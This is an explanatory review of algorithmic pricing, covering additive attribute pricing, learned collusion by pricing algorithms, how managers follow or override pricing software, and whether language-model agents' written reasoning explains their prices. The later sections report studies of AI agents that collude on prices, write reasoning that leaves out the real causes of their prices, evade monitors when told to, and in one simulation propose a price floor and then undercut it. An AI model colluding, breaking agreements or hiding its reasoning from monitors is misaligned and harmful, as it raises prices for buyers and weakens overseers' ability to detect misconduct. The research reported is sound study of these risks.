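A seller with many similar products may want to explain why one costs more than another. In *Learning to Price*, Sethuraman and Lakshminarayanan (2026) price a product by adding up separate prices for its attributes. In one of their invented examples, storage costs 14.69, a camera 17.78 and a display 24.30. A phone with a camera and display costs 42.08, and one with storage and a camera costs 32.47. The first phone costs 9.61 more because the display costs 9.61 more than the storage.

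Sethuraman and Lakshminarayanan's algorithm, ADEPT, learns the attribute prices by trial and error. In each round it shifts them slightly in a random direction, observes the total revenue, and uses the result to adjust them. Sethuraman and Lakshminarayanan prove an upper limit on its regret, the revenue it loses compared with the best fixed attribute prices. This limit grows with the number of rounds to the power of 3/4, so with sixteen times as many rounds, the limit per round is half as high. In simulations with 60 products and 50,000 rounds, ADEPT had lower regret than two other learning methods, including after sudden changes in demand.

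The paper uses real data only to check whether product attributes predict existing prices. For about 39,000 grocery products, attributes explained 60 to 80 percent of the variation in price. This doesn't show that the existing prices were profitable, or that adding up attribute prices is a good way to set new ones.

The regret figures don't show the loss from making prices additive either. Suppose the best price is 20 for a phone with just a good camera, 20 for one with just a good display, and 60 for one with both, because buyers especially want the two together. If additive pricing sets the camera and display at 20 each, the phone with both has to be priced at 40. ADEPT's regret leaves out this loss because it compares the algorithm only with the best additive prices.

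Even a readable price can be misunderstood. In another of their examples, all three attributes have the same basic demand, but storage has an importance weight of 1.5, the camera 1.2 and the display 1.0. Storage is priced at 8.94, the camera at 11.40 and the display at 13.50. The attribute with the lowest weight costs the most because a larger weight in the demand formula makes buyers more sensitive to price. A manager who told customers that the display costs most because it matters most would have misread the model.

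### Sellers with named states and moves

Calvano and colleagues could inspect everything their simulated sellers had learned but struggled to describe it. Banerjee (2026), in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, uses the same demand and costs but gives the sellers information that an economist would find meaningful. Each seller observes:

- its own price level and its rival's, in five bands from very low to very high;
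- whether the rival's latest movement was a sharp cut, a mild cut, no change, a mild rise or a sharp rise;
- whether that movement has been fleeting, brief or sustained.

This gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 3 = 375 possible states. That is more than the 225 in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, but each can be described in words, such as "both prices are high and the rival has just cut sharply". The seller then chooses one of six moves relative to its rival's current price. It can go four, three or one steps below that price, match it, or go one or three steps above it, where a step is about 0.08.

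Banerjee trained 100 pairs of sellers that used a neural network to estimate the long-run profit from each move in each state. After a million periods, Banerjee switched off experimentation, and the sellers charged 1.646 on average, 11.75 percent above the competitive benchmark of 1.473. When Banerjee held a rival's price two steps lower for five periods, the other seller cut its own price by about 0.057. When the rival's price was two steps higher, the other seller raised its own by about 0.099. The sellers that Epivent and Lambin studied, by contrast, started price wars after price rises as well as price cuts.

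Banerjee describes this pattern as punishing price cuts and accommodating price rises. A seller that always matched its rival would also follow it down and up, so the effect on profit is better evidence, as in Calvano and colleagues' experiment. In each of 800 tests, Banerjee forced one seller to cut its price by three steps from a high level. On average, the cut raised that seller's profit by 0.042 in the first period but reduced its later profits by 0.288. This later loss explains why the seller doesn't normally cut its price, and an attribution of the current price would not have revealed it.

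Banerjee then tested the explanation by changing the market. A seller that cut its price far enough could now secure half of all demand for five periods, which protected it from much of its rival's reaction. Newly trained sellers charged only 6.23 percent above the benchmark, and the same forced cut became profitable. This supports the explanation, but the change also raised the cut's first-period profit from 0.042 to 0.153. Weaker punishment may therefore not be the only reason prices fell.

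Two sellers that both charged 1.646 would earn about 57 percent of the extra profit available from joint pricing, compared with 85 percent in Calvano and colleagues' experiment. It is unclear whether the simplified states caused the lower profit, because the learning method, the available moves and the length of training also differed. An auditor could list the chosen move for all 375 states, but the list would not show why the network assigns a higher value to one move than another.

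### Should readable models replace explained ones?

In a 2019 article that Drissi and colleagues cite, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. One of her arguments is that a separate explanation must sometimes be wrong about the model, because if it always matched, nobody would need the original. For example, the two hotel rules had the same conditional Shapley values, but anyone who read the rules could tell them apart.

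Readable rules also help an investigator understand how several systems interact. If both hotels use the original rule and publish it, she can calculate that their prices will settle at 140 on event nights and 100 on other nights. She could not work this out from the hotels' attributions, each of which would assign 15 to the other hotel's price.

An objection to Rudin's view is that a simplified policy may omit something important. The airline's rules ignore how many premium seats are left, because that information wasn't available when the system set prices. Instead, the optimiser kept predicted upgrade sales close to their past level. Banerjee says that the 375 states are "not claimed to be a sufficient statistic", meaning they may leave out information that matters for pricing. For example, the seller can't distinguish between prices in the same band, or between histories that differ only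 in what happened more than eight periods ago.

These omissions can reduce profit, but they don't make the explanation false. If the airline's rules ignore the number of seats left on a flight, that number isn't a reason for the price a passenger sees. An explanation is wrong, however, if it leaves out something the software does use. For a manager who has to answer for her prices, losing a little profit seems better than giving passengers a wrong explanation.

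The size of the loss depends on the market. In the upgrade example with invented numbers, using one rule instead of two lost 4 out of 36, or about 11 percent, which many firms would refuse to give up. A hotel could measure its own loss by randomly assigning some nights to a readable policy and others to an unrestricted one. None of these three studies compared a readable policy with an unrestricted version of the same system.

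Rudin's advice is also harder to follow for the demand model than for the pricing rule. COAT's rules are readable, but the estimates behind them are not. A simple formula would be easier to check, but it could still mispredict guests' demand, as the hotel's formula did during the festival.

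## Do managers decide better when they can see an algorithm's reasons?

If the hotel's manager decides better when the software shows its reasons for recommending 160, that could mean that she accepts good advice more often, that the hotel earns more, or that she understands how a price of 130 would have affected bookings. She could accept every recommendation without understanding any of them, and accepting them loses money when the software's demand model is wrong, as it was during the festival.

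### Why fashion staff overruled the model they could read

At Tapestry, the company behind Coach, Kate Spade and Stuart Weitzman, allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) ran a field experiment there with two models, described in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*. According to Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, the allocators made half their decisions with a model that was easy to understand, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. They made the other half with a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of data as well as promotions and holidays, and was much harder to follow.

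When allocators felt very uncertain, they accepted more recommendations from the machine-learning model than from the readable one and did their job better with it, although the two models performed about equally well. Overruling the readable model led to more frequent stockouts, fewer sales and lower revenue.

To find out why, DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten decision makers, two managers and two of the algorithm's developers. Both models gave advice that conflicted with the allocators' first judgement. When the readable model did so, allocators looked for the fault in its reasoning and made up stories about how its inputs led to its outputs. The researchers call this overconfident troubleshooting, because the allocators overestimated how well they understood complex processes.

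Suppose a store sold 10, 20 and 30 of a handbag in the last three weeks, and the model weights those weeks 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. It recommends sending 2 + 6 + 15 = 23 bags. An allocator can see that 15 of the 23 come from last week alone. She decides that a street fair caused last week's sales, and sends 12. If the bag is actually becoming popular, the store runs out. She knew how last week's sales entered the calculation, but the calculation doesn't include why they rose, so she had to guess.

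Allocators could not examine the machine-learning model's reasoning. When they were unsure, they relied on knowing that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the model.

The experiment is harder to interpret because the models differed in readability, in the data they used, and in what staff knew about who had worked on them. DeStefano and colleagues attribute the higher acceptance to the combination of an unreadable model and the involvement of co-workers. The Tapestry study is therefore good evidence that a readable model can do worse in practice, but weaker evidence that readability was the reason. To isolate readability, a firm would have to give everyone the same recommendations from the same model and show the reasons to a random half.

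Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Is It So Hard for AI to Win User Trust?* describes other experiments, run as paid tests, in which readability had no significant effect on trust. Some participants stopped trusting the AI after a single failure, while others trusted it too much. In one pattern, participants started with an estimate of 25 percent, saw the AI's estimate of 50, and changed their answer to 75, twice as far as the advice would justify even if it were perfect.

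### Showing managers the goal

Zara's managers overruled their software for a different reason. They were pursuing another goal. The fashion retailer holds clearance sales of about 10 to 12 weeks, and one manager per country decides each week which prices to cut. Managers used to cut a price if the stock would outlast the sale at the current rate of selling. In 2008 Zara introduced software that forecasts demand and recommends the prices it predicts will bring in the most revenue. In a pilot in two countries, it raised clearance revenue by 5.8 percent.

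The old rule and the software can produce different prices from the same data. Suppose 100 sweaters are left with four weeks to go, and 20 a week sell at a price of 20. The stock would last five weeks, so a manager following the old rule would cut the price. At 15, all 100 would sell and bring in 1,500. Keeping the price at 20 would bring in 1,600, with 20 sweaters left over.

*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examines seven Zara clearance campaigns after the pilot. In the winter 2010 sales, managers followed 61.0 percent of recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4 percent in countries with franchises. Managers often cut prices when the software recommended no change. The median recommended cut was zero, while the median cut they made was 19.9 percent. Their pay rose with revenue, so they had no financial reason to put clearing stock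 ahead of revenue. But their screens still prominently displayed stock and speed of sales, as the old weekly reports had.

Zara then changed the screens twice. It first added the revenue measure that the software was maximising, which had no significant effect on how often managers followed the advice. It later added a reference point to compare that figure with. Together, the changes raised adherence among franchise managers by 9.5 percentage points, from 46.4 percent to about 56 percent. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca report that the changes also helped increase revenue.

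This is compatible with the Tapestry result, because Zara showed its managers what the software was designed to achieve and how well their own prices did by that standard, rather than how it calculated a price. That gave them less to troubleshoot. The evidence comes from a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares changes over time between groups, so it depends more on assumptions than a randomised test would. Adherence is also an imperfect sign of persuasion because, as Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca point out, a manager who charges the recommended price may already have had that price in mind.

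Firms can also let staff contribute to the advice. Kawaguchi (2019), in *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, ran a field experiment at a Japanese vending-machine business, where an algorithm recommended which drinks to stock. Workers were reluctant to follow it, but became more willing once it took their own sales forecasts into account. They used its advice mainly for machines with volatile sales and avoided it for the busiest ones. The effects on sales were largely similar to those on what workers stocked.

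Blending a worker's forecast into the algorithm's changes the advice without explaining anything to him. If the algorithm forecasts sales of 40 cans of iced tea and the worker forecasts 20, a blended forecast of 30 requires a smaller change to his plans than 40 would. He may therefore comply because he feels the advice is partly his, or just because he has less to change.

### When following advice hardly pays

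Hotel managers who receive price advice often follow it but earn little from it. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* covers nine hotels and millions of recommendations. When managers changed a price, they copied the recommended one 84 percent of the time on average. But they changed the price of a given room and date only about once a month, while the software updated its recommendation four times as often. The researchers estimate that managers using the advice reduced the expected loss from wrong prices by only 1 to 2 percent, compared with never changing prices. Letting the software set prices directly would have reduced the loss by 4 to 36 percent, depending on the hotel. These estimates come from a model fitted to the hotels' data, not from hotels that switched to automatic pricing.

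About 80 percent of the estimated gain from full automation comes from changing prices more often. Better explanations would not give managers more time to do this, and reading them would take up some of the time they have.

The strategic bias in the software's recommendations exaggerated price changes by an estimated factor of 1.2. Suppose a hotel charges 100 and can sell 110 − 0.5p rooms at price p, so the best price is 110. The software recommends 112 because a busy manager is more likely to act on a larger change. If she ignores it, the hotel earns 6,000. If she follows it, the hotel earns 6,048, only 2 less than the maximum, so the exaggeration helps if she would have ignored a recommendation of 110. An attribution tool would divide the whole increase of 12 among inputs such as searches and rivals' prices, even though 2 of the 12 was added to get her attention.

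Advice can also raise a firm's profit without containing any new knowledge of demand. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer modeled how each salesperson at an American metals retailer set prices, using that person's past prices but not whether customers had accepted them. For eight working days, the firm randomly chose which of more than 2,000 price quotes would come with the model's recommendation. Profit was 11 percent higher on those quotes, or $10.95 per product line. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer attribute the gain to more consistent pricing, because people price similar orders inconsistently. A salesperson could therefore benefit from the recommendations without understanding how customers respond to price.

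Their simulations suggest that using the model's price for every quote would raise profit by 4.9 percent over the salespeople's own prices. Sending unusual or complex orders to a person and the rest to the model would raise profit by 7.8 percent.

Managers did better than an algorithm in a recent experiment on allocation. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, studied Peru's environmental enforcement agency, which randomly gave analysts lists of cases drawn up either by managers or by an algorithm. Replacing the managers' lists with the algorithm's reduced the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points. So departures from an algorithm's advice are not always errors.

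### Satisfied but not informed

People can like an explanation that tells them very little. *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm* (2020) reports a field experiment with a technology firm and several online experiments on explanations of how an algorithm works and explanations of what it is for. Participants considered a statement of purpose fair even when the algorithm pursued its fair goal by an unfair mechanism. For example, a hotel that adds 20 percent to phone bookings could tell callers that its software "keeps rooms affordable for families". Callers might be satisfied and never learn that booking online would have been cheaper.

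Explanations can make people feel better informed without making them more likely to accept advice. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) tested four ways of ordering the explanations for a recommendation to consumers. When the order followed the user's own way of interpreting recommendations, 63.1 percent gave their understanding the highest rating, compared with 32.8 to 44.3 percent for the other orders. They accepted 39.3 percent of recommendations, compared with 41.0 to 45.9 percent for the other orders, but these differences could be due to chance. The ratings measure how well people thought they understood, and at Tapestry, people's belief that they understood was part of the problem.

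The field studies of managers mainly measure acceptance of recommendations and financial results. The Tapestry interviews come closest to measuring understanding, since they suggest that allocators misjudged what they knew, but they are accounts from 14 people at one company. In a direct test, the hotel's manager would predict how many rooms she would sell at 90 and at 110, and a coin toss would then decide which price to charge. If seeing the software's reasons improved her predictions, she would have learned something about her guests. Accepting more recommendations without predicting better would show only that she trusted the software more, whether or not that trust was warranted.

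Pricing software's forecasts can easily be mistaken for reliable estimates of what would happen at a different price. When a Zara manager changed a recommended price, the system recalculated its revenue forecast using the same demand model that had produced the recommendation. If the model was wrong about how customers respond to price, the new forecast was wrong too.

### Approving thousands of prices

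A hotel with five types of room that takes bookings a year ahead has 1,825 prices to manage. If the software updates each price weekly and the manager spends 30 seconds on each update, she needs about 15 hours a week. At Zara, managers had to set hundreds of prices every week.

Zara's managers coped with heavier workloads in two ways. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each additional price to set made a manager 6.8 percent more likely to depart from the recommendation, and the departures were larger. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that these managers were going back to their old habit of merging price categories, which left fewer prices to set. Franchise managers instead showed a weak tendency to leave more decisions to the software. Neither group seems to have responded by studying the recommendations more closely.

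When managers approve prices in bulk, their approvals no longer show that anyone has checked the prices. At the nine hotels, accepting a set of recommendations took one click, while entering a different price meant opening other screens. When managers changed a price after the recommendation had moved by more than 10 percent of the current price, they copied the recommendation 95 percent of the time. A faulty recommendation would cost most when the change is large. A log of these approvals would look like near-total agreement whether a manager had checked every price or none.

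The hotel also loses the benefit of what the manager knows. The researchers estimate that hotel managers had access to potentially very precise information about the right price but rarely used it. When a manager approves prices in bulk, she doesn't adjust them for a wedding she has heard about, even though she is formally responsible for the decision.

A simple price limit can prevent some mistakes without anyone having to read the algorithm's reasons. It would have prevented two that Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention: a textbook that automated sellers priced at $23 million, and thousands of products that software priced at £0.01, which cost some small vendors up to £100,000. Some pricing companies already let software make changes within a set range and require approval only outside it, so managers have fewer cases to review and more time for each. But no one reviews a wrong price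 inside the range, such as 160 when the best price is 110.

### Overrides are causes too

If the software recommends a price of 160 and the manager charges 130, an explanation of the price has to include her reasons as well as the software's. A manager's timing also matters. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a study of store managers who receive automatic advice on reordering stock, finds that they delay orders the system recommends and rush to place orders it doesn't. A shelf may therefore be empty because a manager acted too late on good advice.

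Overrides also distort the records firms use to judge them. Suppose one sweater sells 30 units a week at a price of 20, while a less popular one sells 10 at 20 and 14 at 15. The software recommends 20 for both, but a manager cuts the less popular one to 15, which raises its weekly revenue from 200 to 210. In the records, the sweater at the recommended price earns 600 and the one at her price earns 210, so her override appears to have reduced revenue.

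*How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023), a summary of the Zara study from IESE, one of the researchers' business schools, reports that managers who departed from the software's advice more often achieved less revenue. Departing from the advice may have lost them money, but they were also more likely to do so when stock was selling slowly, which could itself explain the lower revenue. The pilot is better evidence that the software's prices were worth following.

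The quality of overrides also varies widely. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues find that human interventions in algorithmic pricing can reduce profit, especially those that looked unpromising beforehand. A firm that wants to keep only the good overrides therefore can't rely on their average effect on profit.

Firms may even change their software's recommendations because they expect people to reject them. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) argues that software should account for how likely people are to follow its recommendations, in order to improve results, not to increase agreement. It cites a study of Alibaba's warehouses, where the system changed the recommended box size when packers were more than 50 percent likely to overrule it. Overruling fell by 19.3 percent and packing time by 4.5 percent. This seems sensible, but it means the logged recommendation is no longer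 what the software calculated to be best. To explain a price, an investigator then needs the price the software calculated to be best, the price it recommended and the price the manager charged.

When an experiment tests software that advises people, the result depends on how they respond to the advice as well as on the software. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulates judges who respond less to a risk-assessment tool when it is less accurate, and finds that this behaviour changes the tool's measured effect on their decisions. Similarly, a pricing tool could appear useless when tested on sceptical managers but prove valuable, or harmful, once they trusted it.

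The hotel can measure the effect of overrides separately by randomising them. Whenever the manager wants to replace 160 with 130, she records her price and her reason, and a coin toss decides which of the two prices the hotel charges. After enough nights, the difference in revenue shows what her overrides are worth, and she can compare the nights when she cited a wedding with those when 160 just seemed too high. Half of her good corrections would go unused during the test, so the hotel would need to let her correct obvious errors without a coin toss and leave those nights out of the comparison.

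## Do the reasons that language-model agents write explain their prices?

A language-model agent sets prices by generating text and can give a reason for every change, whereas managers seldom write theirs down. Suppose the hotel's agent writes that searches for Saturday have doubled, so it is raising the price to 160. Anyone can read that, which isn't true of a table with thousands of learned values.

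Suppose a language-model agent prices a hotel room at 160 and writes that it did so because searches were unusually high. The hotel can test this explanation if it kept a copy of everything the model received. It changes the searches to a normal level, leaves the rest of the text the same, and runs the model 100 times, because the output varies from run to run. If the average price falls to 120, the searches mattered. If it stays near 160, the agent would have charged about the same without the extra searches, and the stated reason is wrong. The hotel should also change things the agent did not mention. If the searches mattered but lowering a rival hotel's price in the text also brings the average down to 125, the stated reason was true but incomplete.

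Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it matches what drives the model's output. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) uses much the same test. Changing the factors described as decisive in the reasoning should change the model's answer in the way the reasoning implies.

The hotel can also change what the agent wrote while keeping the market data the same. If the price then changes, the text was one of the causes of the price. But something else, perhaps the wording of its instructions, led the agent to write the original text, and the agent may never mention it.

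### Two instructions, two price levels

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer experimentally changed both the instructions and the text. Their simulated market closely follows Calvano and colleagues', but both sellers used OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of Q-learning. The competitive price in this market is 1.47, and the price that maximizes the sellers' joint profit is 1.92.

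In each of 300 periods, an agent received its instructions, its cost per unit, and up to 100 periods of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit. It also received two files it had written in the previous period, one of plans and one of insights. It then explained its reasoning, rewrote the files and set a price. The sellers could communicate only through their prices, and nobody told them how demand worked or that the rival was software.

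The files were the agent's only memory apart from the market history, and it did worse without them. When a single agent was alone in the market, it settled at the best price in all 12 runs with both files, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them after every period.

Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, P1 and P2. Both made long-run profit the top priority and told the agent to explore many strategies. P1 added that the agent should not take actions that "undermine profitability". P2 mentioned risky or aggressive options and said that pricing below the competitor would typically increase sales. Neither mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars.

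They ran each version 21 times, with both sellers using the same one, and averaged the last 50 periods. Under P2, the average price was 1.689 and the average profit was 28.6. Profit would be 22.3 at the competitive price and 33.75 at the joint maximum, so the sellers captured about 55 percent of the extra profit available. Under P1, prices were much higher, sometimes above the price that maximizes joint profit, and profits were close to the maximum.

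The wording caused this difference, because the researchers changed nothing else. P2 doesn't seem to have worked by telling the agent anything new, since P1 agents also agreed, 20 times out of 20, that undercutting a competitor typically sells more. A merchant could choose P1 in good faith, and asking the model about collusion would not reveal the problem. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered no.

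*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) found a similar gap between the two prompts with another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, although the outcomes were further from the joint maximum. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 runs with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, and the sellers captured about 43 percent of the extra profit. The high prices persisted, but Fish and colleagues didn't report P2 runs for this model, so it is unclear whether the wording still matters as much.

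### Inserting a fear of price wars

To find out why the agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues split the plans from all 42 runs into 88,419 sentences and searched them for "price war" or "pricing war". Of the 239 sentences they found, a program that compares meanings classed 221 as closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one. P1 agents wrote about 60 percent of those 221. The researchers also sorted all the sentences into 20 groups by meaning and found that P1 agents wrote relatively more than P2 agents about sustaining prices and relatively less about undercutting and exploring.

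These are correlations, so the researchers then changed the text. They restarted each run from an early period, between the 2nd and the 13th, and replaced one agent's plans with a single sentence advising against drastic price cuts or constant undercutting, which could start a price war. They also erased the agent's insights in case they contradicted the new plan. Over 3,024 such trials, the next price was on average 0.039 higher than in the original runs, or about 9 percent of the gap between the competitive and joint-profit prices.

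Erasing the insights could account for part of this change. In another 4,032 trials, the researchers inserted sentences that recommended undercutting, and prices were 0.038 lower on average. Both sets of trials used the same runs and periods and erased the same insights. The difference of 0.077 between them therefore comes from the inserted sentences, which shows that an agent's written plans affect its next price.

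It is much less clear that writing about price wars kept the agents' prices high in the original runs. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the roughly 25,000 sets of plans from those runs contained a sentence about avoiding a price war. If each such sentence raised the next price by 0.039, the average price would rise by less than 0.001. The total effect could be larger, because a high price in one period may also encourage high prices later.

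Fish and colleagues acknowledge that the sentences are rare. Because inserting them raised prices by only 0.020 in P1 runs, compared with 0.058 in P2 runs, they infer that P1 agents were already inclined to avoid price wars, even though the agents' plans typically didn't mention it. If so, someone reading the plans would usually miss this part of the explanation.

Another of their experiments suggests that counting such sentences is a poor guide to prices. They changed P2 to say that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, which should make a rational seller worry less about retaliation. The average price hardly changed from P2's, at 1.685. But the plans were 1.8 times as likely to express concern about price wars as under P2, and about as likely as under P1.

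The prices themselves show some signs of retaliation. When one seller's price was 0.10 lower, the other's next price was lower on average by about 0.01 under P1 and about 0.002 under P2. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with reward and punishment, but the responses are small. Because the analysis uses only prices the agents chose themselves, it also doesn't show whether a forced price cut would have been profitable.

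### How often does written reasoning leave out a cause?

In other fields, researchers often test faithfulness by inserting a hint into a question. If the hint changes the model's answer but the reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning omits a cause of the answer. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, cite 2025 work by Chen and others in which reasoning models disclosed their use of such hints less than 20 percent of the time. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes models that changed their answers when researchers reordered multiple-choice options, then gave logical-sounding reasons that hid the real cause.

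*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task well. It also cites work showing that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A pricing agent that could choose a price of 160 from a few numbers without writing anything would have little need for its written reasoning to be faithful.

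Newer models aren't necessarily easier to check. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model's monitorability, roughly how well others can detect misbehaviour from its reasoning, was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its reasoning text and is less likely to include incriminating information there. It could sometimes evade monitors when OpenAI told it to. OpenAI also says that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall, and that it has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text. These tests did not involve pricing, but they are a reason not to treat such a model's written reasoning as a complete record.

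Lee and Park compared agents' reasons with their prices. They had nine models set prices in a market like Fish and colleagues', in runs of 300 rounds. In the two-seller markets, another language model listed the causal claims in each agent's reasoning, such as that the rival's price affects its own price. Lee and Park then used statistical tests to identify which quantities in the record helped to predict others. GPT-5's claims matched the record best, scoring 0.937 out of 1, and its sellers captured 56 percent of the extra profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5's claims scored only 0.678, but its sellers captured 98 percent.

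An agent can describe its pricing accurately and still charge high prices, as GPT-5 did. Faithful reasoning can even describe the cooperation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often stated cooperative aims, and its prices were consistent with them.

Its low score is harder to interpret, because the statistical tests can detect a link only if prices move. If two hotels charge 160 every night, neither price helps predict the other, even if each agent would immediately retaliate against a cut. An agent that wrote about watching its rival would then appear unfaithful. This could have happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose sellers were so close to the joint maximum that their prices may have changed little. Lee and Park suggest also testing agents on hypothetical rival prices, which would help settle the question.

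### Changing the activations instead of the text

A language model computes each word from internal numbers called activations. In *Position: Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents*, Riemer and colleagues (2026) changed the activations of a small, openly available version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They let pairs of agents compete, then replayed each period many times to find the decisions after which profits tended to rise or fall most. They calculated a direction in the activations from 50 decisions that promoted collusion and 50 that promoted competition, then added different amounts of that direction to the activations while the model was generating text.

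Without this steering, the sellers captured 44 percent of the extra profit. Steering them towards competition reduced their share to 1 percent, and steering them towards collusion raised it to 78 percent. Yet when another model read their reasoning and estimated the probability that they were colluding, its average estimate stayed between 32 and 34 percent. A panel of seven judge models also found no significant trend.

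Riemer and colleagues conclude that what these agents write can be separated from what they do. But a different score, for reasoning about higher prices, did rise with the steering (a correlation of 0.77), so the reasoning may have contained clues that the judges missed because they were asked about collusion. The experiment shows that changing this direction was enough to move prices, but not that the direction raised prices in the unsteered model.

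An owner's written instructions can also be a poor guide to an agent's prices. When Riemer and colleagues told the agents to avoid collusion, the average price rose from 1.669 to 1.900 and the sellers' share of the extra profit fell to 19 percent, so both buyers and sellers were worse off.

Labels for internal states can also mislead. In *A Push Down the Mountain*, Margolin (2026) had the open model Gemma 3 play a bank's silver trader in a simulation based on a real price-fixing case. A trader at another bank repeatedly asked it to help move the price. The agent traded as asked after 5 percent of neutral requests and 25 percent of requests that mentioned a loss. Margolin then recorded the model's activations on texts about losses and injected them into the model. If these activations explained why mentioning a loss made the agent comply more often, injecting them should have had the same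 effect. Instead, the agent refused all 60 requests when activations for loss or blame were injected. The study is unfinished and used a small model, but it shows why researchers need to test what an internal state does before using it as an explanation.

### Agents that ran a shop

In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. Its tools included notes, web search, a way to talk to customers and control over prices (Willison, *Project Vend*). Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent, which had made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully.

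In a second phase, Anthropic added another agent as manager. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, according to The Decoder, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. But Anthropic also gave the shop customer-management software, opened new locations and kept changing the system's design, so researchers can't tell from the shop's records how much of the improvement came from the manager. They also can't return a real shop to an earlier day and replace one message, as Fish and colleagues did in their simulation.

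Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, in which a model manages a simulated vending-machine business for a simulated year. In a 2026 competition, three models could email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). In an account quoted by Reece (2026), the models were all buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

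The emails explain the agreement well, because the agreement came about through them. But they don't explain the price of $2.14. Anyone who took Sol's proposal as its own plan would have expected at least $2.15. To investigate the cut, a researcher could restart the simulation just before it and change the rivals' replies or Sol's notes.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. If both models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which might partly explain why it formed more cartels. Andon Labs found that email volume could not be the full explanation, because the share of emails about coordination was also more than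 twice as high for Fable 5. The logs can't show how many cartels resulted from the extra emails, but Andon Labs could find out by giving both models the same email limit.

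## What can outsiders learn without access to the system?

A guest, a journalist or a competition authority usually can't run a randomized experiment inside a hotel's pricing software or inspect the values it has learned. They can still record the prices it posts, ask many people to check the same room at once, collect people's own records, or compare hotels before and after they buy the software.

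| Method | Question it can answer | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting posted prices over time | When do prices change, and by how much? | Sales, costs, and the reason for each change |
| Many people checking one item at the same moment | Do different people see different prices? | Why one person got a particular price, and what it did to sales |
| Records donated by workers or customers | How have people's actual pay or bills changed? | People who did not donate, and the software's objective |
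| Comparing markets before and after firms adopt the software | Did adoption raise prices or profit margins? | What the software learned, and the firms' true costs |

Methods further down the table generally give stronger evidence about how the software affects a market, but a simultaneous check is the best of them for finding out whether two people see different prices.

### Collecting posted prices

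Suppose an investigator records the prices of two hotels every few minutes for a month. When hotel A raises its price, hotel B nearly always does the same within the hour. The investigator can't tell from the price history alone whether B's software is tracking A's prices or both hotels are responding to a jump in searches, with A updating its price at ten past the hour and B forty minutes later.

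A pricing mistake can help show whether one hotel's price responds to another's or both respond to a change in searches. If someone at hotel A types 60 instead of 160 and hotel B's price also drops, a change in searches is an unlikely explanation. Without such mistakes, the timing of price changes is often the most informative part of the collected data. Brown and MacKay recorded allergy medicine prices at the five largest online retailers in the United States and found that each retailer changed its prices at regular intervals, which varied widely between retailers. This pattern suggests that software was setting the prices, but it doesn't show what the software was designed to achieve.

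The Dutch consumer and competition authority, ACM, has studied air fares on a much larger scale. It published a draft in September 2026 and will take comments until 9 November, according to Cybernews' *Dutch competition regulator calls for transparency as algorithms take control of prices*. The data covered more than 14 million transactions and 155,000 flights on 56 European routes between July 2022 and July 2025, as Blick's *Wird der Flug teurer, weil du ihn mehrmals suchst?* reports. On average, airlines charged 30 to 35 different prices for seats on the same flight, and one ticket in three cost at least 40 percent more than the average. Average fares fell slowly until about two months before departure, then rose steeply, according to Metro's *Vliegtickets veranderen tot 35 keer van prijs* (2026).

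The figure of one in three implies that many passengers paid well below the average, even though it sounds like overcharging. If the average covers all tickets on a flight, and a third of them cost at least 40 percent more than it, the other two thirds must have cost at least 20 percent less on average, because ⅓ × 1.4 + ⅔ × 0.8 = 1. Nobody could work out either number from posted fares alone, because posted fares don't show how many tickets were sold at each price. An airline may offer a fare of 300 for three weeks and sell two seats at that price. Counting tickets requires sales records, which few outsiders have.

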